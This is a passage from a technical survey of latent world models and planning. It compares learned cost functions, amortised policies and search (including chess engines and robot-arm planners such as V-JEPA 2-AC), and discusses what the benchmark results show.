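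The representation does contain the dot's position, since a linear formula fitted to it recovers 99% of the variation in position on new examples. Singh replaced the original cost with the straight-line distance between positions decoded by this formula. A second replacement cost was a small network trained on pairs of recorded frames to predict how many frames lay between them. The encoder, the predictor and the search stayed the same. On goals 100 steps away, success rose from 26% to 88% with the decoded positions and to 98% with the learned cost.

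The learned cost correlates less closely with straight-line distance than the decoded positions do (0.82 against 0.99), but it partly accounts for the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart, it is on average 24% higher when the wall lies between them, whereas squared latent distance is 4% lower. This is consistent with its better result, although the difference between 98% and 88% is only five episodes out of 50.

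With the original LeWorldModel team's released weights, the order was reversed. The planner reached 14% of the distant goals using latent distance, 34% using the learned cost, and 70% using the simple linear cost. Singh's explanation is that the learned cost was trained only on encodings of real frames, while the planner applies it to predicted encodings, which are less accurate in this model. The learned cost's average error rose from 10 frames on real encodings to 18 on predicted ones.

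That can only be part of the explanation. The 34% result comes from a version trained on predicted encodings as well, which reduced the error to about 8 frames, yet the learned cost that reached 98% on the other model had an average error of almost 13 frames. Average error evidently does not capture what makes a learned cost useful to a planner.

Singh also compared four sets of weights. The planner reached distant goals more often when the order of the latent distances better matched the order of the true distances. The best long-distance planner, with 80% success, had the least accurate predictor of those with a published error. The figures do not quite support Singh's claim that success fell as accuracy rose across all four sets. The most accurate model succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 14% for the less accurate original weights, and one set has no accuracy figure.

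The study has clear limits. TwoRoom is a toy environment, each set of weights comes from a single training run, and Singh worked alone.

### Does the problem go beyond one study?

Other groups have found the same problem with more models and more tasks. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on TwoRoom three times. The part of the representation that encodes position contributed only 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance to the goal, so the planner ranked plans almost entirely by other differences between the representations. Using the position part alone raised success from 1.7% to 90.8%. In a separate test, a cost learned from the time between recorded frames raised success from 7.0% to 96.7%.

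*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement cost that requires no further network training. The method links each recorded representation to its close neighbours and measures the shortest path through these links, much as a road map gives the distance by road rather than in a straight line. The paper tests this cost on four tasks, with 300 pairs of start and goal at each distance. On TwoRoom goals 75 steps away, success rose from 27% to 95%.

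A smaller test replaced the predictor with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact. Planning with latent distance then reached only 19% of the distant TwoRoom goals, while planning with the path cost reached all of them. Giving the planner four times as many candidate plans raised success with latent distance by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task. The main obstacle on these goals is therefore the cost, rather than the predictions or the amount of search.

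The gains are smaller when the agent has to move an object. At 100 steps, the path cost raised success from 35% to 51% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 13% to 28% on Push-T. You et al. note that small differences matter a great deal at the moment of contact. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube cannot lift it, but the image looks almost the same as one where it can.

Another difficulty with objects is that a planner can get a good score by matching the arm's pose in the goal picture while ignoring the object. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in nine simulated tasks from the Meta-World collection, shifting only the robot's hand by 5 cm added between 2.6 and 14 times as much cost as leaving the object just off target.

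With exact predictions, the planner solved none of 72 such episodes using the usual cost. When Sakib and colleagues kept the same cost but aimed the planner at a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode, it solved 65. This suggests that latent distance can work well when the target is close and lies on a demonstrated route. Outside such a test, no demonstration of the episode exists, so their planner looks for nearby targets in its training recordings. On Push-T goals 150 steps away, this raised success from 5% to 71%.

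### A critic and a learned planner

Sommer and Schilling compared latent distance with a critic trained by temporal-difference learning, using two world models. They also trained a network called RP1 to plan. The table gives the percentage of TwoRoom goals reached, with CEM as the conventional search.

| Planner and cost | Rollouts per decision | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 100 steps | PLDM, 25 steps | PLDM, 100 steps |
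|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, latent distance | 9,000 | 84.0 | 13.3 | 93.3 | 52.0 |
| CEM, critic | 9,000 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 | 49.3 |
| RP1, critic | 9 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 94.0 |

With LeWorldModel, the critic made a large difference on distant goals. With PLDM, it did not help CEM at all on those goals, yet RP1 reached 94% with a critic of the same kind. The search method therefore still matters even with a better cost.

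A learned cost can also make planning worse. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a given pose, replacing latent distance with the critic lowered CEM's success rate with LeWorldModel from 98.7% to 88.0%. The critic is only an estimate, and latent distance already worked well on this task.

RP1 starts from a plan in which every action is zero. It runs the plan through the world model, gets the critic's score for the predicted end state, and calculates the slope of that score with respect to each action. A small network takes in the plan, the score and these slopes, and outputs a change to the plan. The plan is ready after eight revisions, which makes nine rollouts including the first. The network never receives the current state or the goal directly, so it must learn to improve plans in general rather than memorise which action suits which situation.

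RP1 needs about a thousandth as many rollouts as CEM, but the gain in speed is smaller because CEM's candidates run in parallel. In a test on Cube, RP1 was 13 times faster for a single decision and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared one processor. But RP1 must first be retrained for every world model and every planning distance. Its training involves no contact with the environment, though Sommer and Schilling ran 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, model and distance to decide which trained version to keep.

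### Counting the steps to the goal

When the task is to reach a goal, the ideal cost is the number of steps remaining. Sommer and Schilling define it as d*(s, g), the smallest number of actions needed to get from state s to goal g, or infinity if no sequence of actions reaches it. If the goal is reachable and the world is predictable, some action always lowers this number by exactly one. A planner that used this cost would need to look only one step ahead and would never get stuck behind a wall.

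This number can be smaller in one direction than in the other. For example, a robot can push a cup off a table in one move but may have no way of putting it back. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so Sommer and Schilling's critic adds a one-way term to it. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) does the same, and trains the result on the number of forward steps between recorded frames.

Destrade and colleagues trained the encoder so that the distance between two states would match a discounted count of the steps between them, and tested it in a room with a wall and in mazes. With standard training, the system solved 55% of the wall problems with small movements and 54% of the mazes. Training an ordinary distance on steps gave 63% and 49%, and training a one-way distance, which can differ by direction, gave 71% and 63%. The one-way distance did better even where the true number of steps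 is the same in both directions, so part of its advantage may come from greater flexibility.

Distant goals are the hardest to learn. Many critics discount the future, so each further step counts for slightly less than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.98 per step, the hundredth step adds only about 0.13 to the total, and errors in the critic can easily hide a difference that small. Sommer and Schilling use 0.99 for their distant goals, which raises this to about 0.37. The choice of training examples also matters. When Li and colleagues trained their cost only on pairs of frames at most 50 steps apart, it solved 36.7% of a set of TwoRoom problems, compared with 97.5% when the pairs came from the whole length of each recording.

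The cost may not need to be an exact count of the remaining steps. *Time-to-Goal* (Yu and Ye, 2026) trained a cost only on the order of frames, requiring the earlier of two later frames to be closer to the starting frame. Average success on four tasks rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. On Cube, however, success depended heavily on which predicted states the planner scored. Scoring only the last state gave 63.3%, while averaging over all of them gave 4.0%, below the 32.0% achieved with plain latent distance. A true count of the remaining steps would fall as the arm approached the cube, but Yu and Ye suggest that the learned cost stays high, so the planner avoids the approach.

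All these costs are learned from recordings. A recording shows how long somebody took, which may be longer than necessary. The recordings also have gaps. In one TwoRoom test, Li and colleagues' method solved every problem when its training data included many trips through the doorway, but none when such trips were rare.

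## Reactive policies, and the systems between reacting and planning

A planner solves a new optimisation problem for every decision, even if it solved an almost identical one a moment earlier. Amortisation exploits this similarity by training a network on many such problems, so that the network can output an approximate solution to the next one in a single pass. Most of the computation then happens during training, and every later decision benefits from it.

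Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes each problem as

y*(x) = the y that minimises f(y; x)

For a robot, x is the current state, y is an action or a plan, and f is the cost. An amortised model ŷ(x) approximates y*(x) across the range of situations used in training. In one of Amos's examples, from the training of an image model, a network solved 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Amos notes that reinforcement learning researchers almost always amortise control, because their policies often have to act quickly.

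### Training a policy on a planner's output

LeCun's 2022 design uses the planner as the teacher. The agent first plans in Mode-2 and records the best actions it finds, ǎ₀, ǎ₁ and so on. It then adjusts the policy A to reduce

D(ǎₜ, A(sₜ))

where D measures how far the policy's action is from the planner's. Afterwards the agent can react using the policy alone. It can also plan again with the policy's suggestions as its starting point, which shortens the search. This resembles behaviour cloning, but a planner can supply an answer for any state, including states that the policy reaches only through its own mistakes.

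Training a network to copy a planner can fail when several plans are equally good. Suppose a pillar stands in front of the robot, and the planner passes it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the two paths, which leads straight into the pillar. Amos describes training the network to minimise the cost f(ŷ(x); x) of its own output instead. This method needs no solved examples and lets the network learn to pass on one side.

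For the point on a line with its goal at 3, the rule a = 0.4(3 − x) gives the same moves as the planner, so it can replace the planner as long as the problem stays the same.

Now move the goal to 5. The planner needs only a 5 in place of the 3 in its cost, and its first move from 0 becomes 2. The stored rule still moves 1.2 and still homes in on 3. Measured by the new cost, the old plan of two moves of 1.2 costs 8.2, while the best plan, two moves of 2, costs 5. The difference,

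f(ŷ(x); x) − f(y*(x); x)

is the amortisation gap. It was zero for the old goal and is 3.2 for the new one. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, makes the general point that an ordinary policy has to be learned again when the reward changes, whereas a world model can be reused with a new goal.

A policy can avoid this particular failure if the network also receives the goal g as an input and training includes many goals. It can then learn a = 0.4(g − x), which matches the planner for any goal on the line. Many modern policies take a goal or an instruction as input.

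A wall, represented by a prohibitive cost for any position beyond 2, is harder to deal with. With the goal still at 3, the best plan from 0 is now two moves of 1, which ends exactly at the wall. With replanning, each move covers half the remaining distance to the wall, so the point passes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The stored rule moves the point to 1.2, then 1.92, then 2.352, which is beyond the wall. Giving the rule the goal as an input does not help, because the goal has not changed.

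The new best policy is also more complicated than the old one. To the left of −2, the wall is too far away to affect the best move, which is still 0.4(3 − x). Between −2 and 2, the best move is 0.5(2 − x). Adding one term to the planner's cost has added a second piece to the policy. In some problems, the number of pieces grows much faster than the length of the problem's description.

### When the policy is harder to store than the model

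Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a problem of this kind. The state s is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and there are two actions:

action 0: s becomes 2s, without its whole-number part

action 1: s becomes 2s + 2⁻ᴴ, without its whole-number part

The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever s is at least one half, and a small penalty for taking action 1. Later rewards are discounted, and H is roughly the number of steps that still matter. For each action, the next state is a piecewise linear function of the current state, with at most three pieces.

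Writing s in binary makes the best policy clear. Doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left, and the reward depends on the first digit. With H = 4, take s = 0.6875, or 0.10110 in binary. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 leads to 0.0111. The extra 1 in the fourth place reaches the first place three steps later and earns a reward. So the agent should take action 1 whenever the fifth digit of the current state is 0, and action 0 otherwise.

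As s rises from 0 to 1, its fifth digit switches back and forth, dividing the line into 32 stretches. In general the best policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. For H = 20 that is about two million, while the dynamics still have at most three pieces per action. Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy that earns 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H.

This matters for neural networks because the most common type computes functions made of straight pieces, and with one hidden layer of d units it can produce at most d + 1 of them. A planner doesn't need to store the complicated function, because it stores only the dynamics and computes the rest. It can also look k steps ahead and then use a learned estimate of future reward, which needs only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces. Each extra step of planning halves the number of pieces the network has to store, but doubles the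 number of action sequences a simple planner has to compare at inference time.

The result depends on the network being shallow. The rule "look at digit H + 1" is short, and a network with H layers could in principle apply it by doubling the number once per layer until that digit comes to the front, in effect simulating the dynamics internally. Dong and colleagues tried a related design, which repeats the planning calculation within a deep network, and found it hard to train even on a toy problem.

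They also checked whether such problems arise by chance. Of 1,000 problems with random dynamics of at most four pieces per action, 8.6% had best policies with more than 100 pieces. Of the problems generated by a second method, which favoured dynamics with more ups and downs, 68.7% had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. On one of these problems, a standard learner with 16,384 hidden units failed to get close to the best reward after a million attempts. Adding three steps of planning with learned dynamics was enough to get close.

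The evidence from realistic tasks is much weaker. Dong and colleagues looked at simulated humanoids, a robot hand that turns a cube and several robot-arm tasks, and found that a large enough network could represent the best value function for every task. Planning made learning faster on these tasks but did not improve the final result. They also point out that a model can be more complex than a good policy. For example, if a robot has to cross a room where a television is playing, an exact model of the room must predict the programme, but a good policy can ignore it.

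### What later theory adds

Later papers replaced the count of straight pieces with measures from the theory of computation. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) give a simple example in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the reward comes when all are 0. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the reward can be reached only from states with an even number of 1s. Predicting the next state is easy, but judging whether a state has any value means computing whether that number is even, which requires exponentially many components in a logic circuit of fixed depth.

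In this example, the value function is hard to represent, but the simple policy of flipping any two 1s works well. If the number of 1s is odd, the choice of action makes no difference. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer a planner to a policy. If anything, it counts against planners that rely on a critic, because the critic has to represent the value function.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) describes a case in which the policy is hard too. The agent receives a logical formula with true-or-false variables. It can give up at once for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one by one and earn 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 if it does not. The rules are very simple to represent, but the right first move depends on whether any setting makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete,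 and computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method solves every case of it.

A planner has to solve the same problem. With 50 variables, it has about 10¹⁵ settings to search, even if its world model is perfect. Feng and Zhong acknowledge that their result concerns how hard each function is to represent and does not contradict older results on how hard it is to find the best decision. Their theorem does give a reason to learn the model and leave the decision until the formula is known, since most formulas will never come up.

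*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares a planner with an imitation learner on many tasks that share the same dynamics but have different rewards. The planner can use every transition it observes for all the tasks, but the imitation learner can use an expert's action only for the task it belongs to. After K training episodes, the planner's shortfall from the best possible reward is at most proportional to 1/√K on each task, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, there is a worst case in which the average shortfall is proportional to the number of tasks divided by K, up to a ceiling.

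Since 1/K shrinks faster than 1/√K, the guarantee favours planning only when there are very many tasks. The threshold is roughly H⁴|S||A|/ε, where H is the horizon, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the acceptable shortfall. For a horizon of 10, 100 states, 5 actions and a shortfall of 0.1, that is 50 million tasks. The formula leaves out constants and compares worst cases, so the real threshold could be far lower. The planner also needs a way to score tasks it has never seen, and it loses its advantage if it has to learn each task's reward separately.

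### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge generalised the contrast in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, a post written at Conjecture, an AI safety company. A direct optimiser searches for the best response to each situation as it arises. An amortised optimiser learns a function that maps past situations to good responses, then generalises from them to new situations. Millidge's standard example of direct optimisation is tree search, and he counts almost all contemporary machine learning as amortised.

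He argues that with unlimited computation, the direct optimiser would find the true optimum, while the amortised one would find the best possible estimate given its data. If the data contained no good solution, more computation would not help. He concludes that this difference matters for safety, because a direct optimiser can suddenly behave quite unlike anything it has done before, while an amortised one should mostly stay close to the behaviour in its data. He expects advanced AI to combine the two, relying mostly on amortisation.

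A reader objected that unlimited computation could also generate unlimited data, so a system that learns from its own experience would find the same strange solutions as a direct optimiser and learn to produce them. Millidge's argument therefore holds best for systems that learn from a fixed collection of human behaviour, and less well for those that generate their own training data.

Millidge also links direct optimisation with model-based reinforcement learning and amortised optimisation with model-free reinforcement learning. That link doesn't hold for systems that learn a model but use it only in training. His distinction works better for a single computation than for a whole system, because one system often uses both kinds of optimisation. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on his post, treats direct and amortised optimisation as ends of a spectrum.

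### Chess with and without search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value network, which predicts the result of the game from a position. At each turn, it builds a tree of possible continuations. It visits moves more often if they have a high probability or a good predicted result, then plays the move with the most visits.

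Training turns the results of this search into a policy. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principle, uses search to play against itself. Its policy network then learns to reproduce the share of search visits that each move received, and its value network learns to predict who won. This is LeCun's step from Mode-2 to Mode-1, repeated many times. As the policy improves, the search becomes more effective and produces better examples for the policy to learn from.

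The networks can also play without search, so we can directly measure what search adds in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included the networks with and without search. They also trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to imitate Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that relies on search. The table gives the share of 10,000 chess puzzles each player solved and its Elo rating. A player rated 400 Elo higher than its opponent is expected to win about 91% of the game points.

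| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8 |

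Search adds 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. The transformer is rated 412 points below the program it learned from. These differences are amortisation gaps measured in playing strength, though the last is not purely an amortisation gap, because the transformer's input is only the current position, which doesn't show when a repetition is about to force a draw.

The transformer still amortises Stockfish's search well. It has 270 million parameters and learned from 15.3 billion move evaluations, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,900 days to produce. In fast games against humans on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation cannot explain this result, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

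Its typical weakness is in positions that are already won. Ruoss and colleagues trained it to predict the chance of winning, and every forced checkmate counts as 100%, whether it takes three moves or thirty. When several moves are rated equally high, the network may start on one winning plan, switch to another and make no progress. A cost that counted the moves remaining would have distinguished quick wins from slow ones. The researchers instead used Stockfish to choose the move whenever the five best moves were all rated above 99%, so the "searchless" player does use some search to finish its games.

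Ruoss and colleagues built three kinds of player from such networks, ranging from reactive to planning. The simplest outputs a move directly, and is plainly reactive. Another rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating. It compares options at inference time, but never works out the position that a move leads to. The third plans one move ahead, using the rules of chess as a perfect world model. It finds the position after each legal move, rates those positions, and plays the move that leads to the worst one for the opponent.

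In a comparison of small networks, the player that rates moves solved 83.3% of puzzles and the one-step planner 77.5%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of training data, because each position supplies ratings for about 30 moves. A strict definition can separate two players that make much the same calculation and play about equally well.

### Looking ahead inside a network

A policy network that outputs a move in a single pass might still look ahead to future moves within its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in a version of Leela's policy network with search switched off. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Each solution begins with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

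The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues altered the position slightly, recorded the numbers this produced, and substituted them into the original calculation one square at a time. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land had more than three times the effect of replacing those for any unrelated square. It could lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%.

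One part of the network carries information from that future square back to the square of the first move. Setting one number in this part to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, could lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe trained on the network's internal numbers could predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

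This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. It does not show that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers more than one line and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

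The network sometimes finds a good move but doesn't play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the same network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer and the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the later layers favoured safe play, and 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. Counteracting this bias inside the network allowed it to solve 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

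Comparing positions with the network's own value estimate could have corrected most of these errors. In 97% of the cases, the estimate rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. The training target did not cause the errors either, because the search would have given almost all its visits to the right move. The network had learned a good general tendency that fails in rare positions, and a single pass does not check the chosen move against its consequences.

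Sandmann and colleagues also cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025) and by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) as evidence of planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Millidge had doubted that powerful optimisers would form inside present-day networks, because a single pass has a fixed length and cannot branch freely. He said he was unsure, and readers disputed the claim at the time. The chess results support the readers to some extent, though a fixed number of layers still limits how much a network can work out before it answers. Ruoss and colleagues found that deeper networks of the same total size generally solved more puzzles, up to about 16 layers.

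### Planning in training, and planning from a suggestion

The Dreamer systems use predicted outcomes to optimise a policy's weights before the agent has to act, so they do not plan at inference time. Someone could still attach a planner to the same world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) stresses that the planner and the world model have distinct roles even when engineers train them together, and that many planners can share one model.

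Other systems use both a policy and a planner. *pico-WAM* (2026) describes a small system that applies its policy to imagined states to produce a first plan, which the planner then tries to improve. Amos would call this method semi-amortised, because it starts from a learned guess and then evaluates the objective as it refines that guess. Sommer and Schilling's RP1 is also semi-amortised.

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) measures how much the planner contributes in one such system, a robot system called MPAIL2 in which a policy supplies 5% of the candidate plans. On a simulated block-pushing task, the policy's contribution to the score of the best candidates stayed below 20%. Letting the policy act without the planner made performance substantially worse on every task. The paper's explanation is that a planner can work from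 the problem alone, without having to learn the solution as a policy does.

The table sets these systems side by side.

| System | What the optimisation adjusts | When | What it is scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | a plan of 25 actions | before acting | predicted distance to the goal |
| AlphaZero with search | the visits given to each move | at every move | predicted result of the game |
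| AlphaZero's policy network | the network's weights | in training | agreement with the search |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | the network's weights | in training | agreement with Stockfish's ratings |
| the same transformer in play | one move | at every move | its own rating of the move |
| Dreamer | the policy's weights | in training | predicted reward in imagined rollouts |
| RP1 | first a network's weights, then a plan | in training, then before acting | the critic's score for the predicted end state |

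### A definition by degree

A system is objective-driven, in a given kind of decision, to the extent that its action depends on comparing the scores of predicted outcomes at inference time. This definition is more useful than a yes-or-no one, which puts the one-step chess planner and the player that rates moves in different classes and doesn't clearly classify Leela's policy network. Two experiments can measure how much a system's action depends on this comparison.

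One test is to remove the comparison of possible actions and see how much worse the system chooses. AlphaZero loses 693 Elo points, while Dreamer loses nothing because it makes no such comparison when it acts. Leela's policy network falls in between, because disturbing its internal look-ahead lowers the chance of the right move in some positions and has little effect in others.

The other test is to change the cost, leave every trained weight as it is, and see whether the action becomes the best one under the new cost. The planner for the point on a line passes with both the moved goal and the wall. The rule a = 0.4(3 − x) fails with both, and the version that takes the goal as an input passes with the moved goal but fails with the wall. Someone who tests only familiar goals would therefore mistake a well-trained policy for a planner.

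AlphaZero would probably pass in part. If someone reversed the sign of its value network, so that losing positions scored highest, the search would start to favour bad moves, but the policy network would keep directing visits towards good ones. Leela's policy network looks ahead, but it would fail because it has no separate cost to replace. Dreamer would also fail until its policy was retrained, which could be done inside the world model without new real-world experience. A guardrail added to Dreamer's cost after training would not affect its actions until that retraining.

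## Whether planning copes better with new situations

The planner for the point on a line coped with a moved goal and a new wall because its world model was exact. A robot learns its world model from limited recordings, and the model may be wrong in the situations where the robot needs it most. Many researchers still expect planners to cope better than policies, and Zhou, Pan, LeCun and colleagues (2024) explain why in *DINO-WM*. A policy that maps observations straight to actions must contain a solution to every task by the end of training. This is possible only if it was trained on similar scenarios, and nobody can cover all of them in advance. Zhou and colleagues therefore prefer to learn how the world responds and work out the behaviour at run time.

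Their argument has four premises:

1. A system can learn a world model from recordings that carry no task labels.
2. The same world model serves many tasks, because only the cost has to change.
3. Searching over the model finds good actions even where no demonstration exists.
4. Reactive policies fail in those situations.

Even if the first three are all true, planners might have no advantage, because policies might generalise just as well. Testing the argument therefore requires experiments that compare a planner with a policy, and these are less common than experiments that compare one world model with another.

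A situation can also be new in several ways. The goal, the starting position, the layout of the room, the object or the whole laboratory may be new, and a system may cope with one kind of change but not another.

### Learning a world model without task labels

The largest test of the first premise is V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for robot arms. Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained it in two stages (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). In the first, an encoder with about a billion parameters learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Parts of each clip were hidden, and the network had to predict the representation of those parts. The videos contain no robot actions.

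In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the current frame and an action. Each action is a list of seven numbers that describe the change in the hand's position, its orientation and the gripper between consecutive frames. The video came from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. Each clip lasts four seconds and has four frames per second.

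The network was trained without labels showing which task the person was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded. Failed attempts stayed in the data. A fumbled grasp is a bad example for a robot that imitates, but it is still a useful record of what that gripper movement led to.

The recordings still need to include the actions, which internet video doesn't. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, along with the need for recordings that cover enough of the possible states and actions. Droid's footage is also unlabelled but not random, since it comes from people trying to do something sensible with a robot arm on a table.

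Some world models also depend on rewards more than others. Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2, which normally uses rewards to shape its latent representation, on recordings without rewards. Planning with it solved none of the episodes in the four simulated tasks that they scored by success rate. DINO-WM, which takes its representation from the DINOv2 encoder and learns only to predict how that representation changes, solved between 90% and 98% on the same tasks. So the first premise is true of some designs, at least for tabletop robot arms and simulated environments of this size.

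### New goals, new layouts and new objects

Planning's advantage in new situations is clearest for new goals. Assran and colleagues used the same model weights for reaching, grasping, carrying and placing, and changed only the goal picture. Zhou and colleagues tested their planner on 50 random pairs of start and goal for each of four tasks, without training it on any particular goal.

They then changed the environment itself. In one test, the wall and its door were in positions the model had not seen in training. In another, the agent had to push objects with unfamiliar shapes. The table gives the percentage of episodes solved with three world models, all used for planning at inference time. The last column keeps DINO-WM's design but replaces DINOv2 with R3M, an image encoder made for robotics that condenses each image into a single list of numbers.

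| Test | DINO-WM | DreamerV3's world model | DINO-WM with R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall and door, standard task | 96 | 100 | 34 |
| Wall and door in new positions | 82 | 76 | 40 |
| Push-T, standard task | 90 | 30 | 42 |
| Pushing new shapes | 34 | 18 | 16 |

DINO-WM handles a moved door fairly well but a new object badly. The pairs of rows are not exact before-and-after comparisons, because the model for each varied test was trained on varied examples, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 90% to 34%. Zhou and colleagues point out that training included only four shapes, from which the model could not learn the physical properties that determine how an object moves when pushed. More search does not fix this, because the planner predicts the result of every push with the same inaccurate model.

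With the door in a new position, success depends heavily on the encoder. The same planning method succeeded 40% of the time with R3M and 82% with DINOv2's representation, which keeps separate numbers for each patch of the image. A good part of the planner's apparent ability to generalise therefore comes from an encoder that somebody else trained on a huge collection of images, and a reactive policy could use that encoder too.

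Zhou and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the same recordings. It uses DreamerV3 only as a world model for a planner, without its usual policy. The results support the claim that one model can be used for many goals and some new layouts, but they don't show whether such a policy would have failed.

### A planner against a cloned policy on real robot arms

Assran and colleagues made that comparison on real hardware. They set up Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the Droid recordings, and collected no training data in either. The planner used V-JEPA 2-AC and the cross-entropy method to minimise the latent distance to a goal image, and replanned after every action.

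The policy was Octo, an openly available model that takes in images and outputs movements. Its developers had already trained it on more than a million robot trajectories. Assran and colleagues trained it further by behaviour cloning on all of Droid. They used later frames from each recording as goal images, so the policy learned to move towards whatever a goal image showed. They ran each test ten times in each laboratory, varying details such as the object's position. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

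| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10 | 65 |

Over the six tasks with an object, the planner succeeded in 77 of 120 trials and the policy in 25. The difference is far too large to be chance, although the individual figures are rough because each cell has only 20 trials. Both systems moved the box to a new place more often than they grasped it in the grasping test, so differences between rows deserve little weight.

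The policy fails here much as the fourth premise predicts, but the two systems differ in more than whether they plan. V-JEPA 2-AC has a different and much larger visual encoder, trained on a million hours of video. Octo was trained on far more robot data than V-JEPA 2-AC, which used only about 23,000 trajectories. The planner's lead could come from the search, the encoder, or the combination of the two.

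The same study included a third system, Cosmos, a video generator that predicts future images. Assran and colleagues trained it further on Droid and used it as a world model for the same kind of planner. They tested it in the second laboratory on reaching, grasping and moving each of the two objects to a new place. Cosmos succeeded in 10 of 50 trials, Octo in 13 and V-JEPA 2-AC in 31. The planner with the weaker world model did no better than the cloned policy, so planning alone does not explain V-JEPA 2-AC's higher success rate.

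Cosmos was at a disadvantage because it is slow. On a single graphics card, it took four minutes to choose each action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. Moving an object to a new place takes 18 actions, so the computation takes nearly five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and over an hour with Cosmos.

### How far the search had to look

The third premise is that search finds good actions where no demonstration exists. In the timed tests, the planner looked only one action ahead, so it did not work out the full sequence for moving a cup. Each action could move the hand by at most about 13 centimetres, and the planner chose the one whose predicted result looked most like the goal picture.

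This greedy method would do poorly on a task that requires a detour. To put a cup in a new place, the arm must first go to the cup, which may make the scene look less like the final picture. Assran and colleagues therefore supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the cup in the gripper and one with the cup near its destination. The system worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the final one for four. The researchers had thus done the longer-range planning themselves, which they acknowledge by listing tasks without intermediate pictures among the problems still to solve.

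They also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. The model has to infer from a single image which way "left" is for the robot, and the robot's base is often out of view. In one test, where the correct movement was 10 centimetres, the model gave its best score to a movement of about 5 centimetres. Frequent replanning makes such an error tolerable. Choosing a camera position that worked well for the planner may have given it an advantage in the comparison with Octo.

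The evidence for the third premise is therefore good when goals are nearby. In DINO-WM's version of Push-T, goals were at most 25 steps away. But the failures on distant TwoRoom goals show that a planner with a sound world model can still head the wrong way because of its cost function.

### Planning and reinforcement learning on the same data

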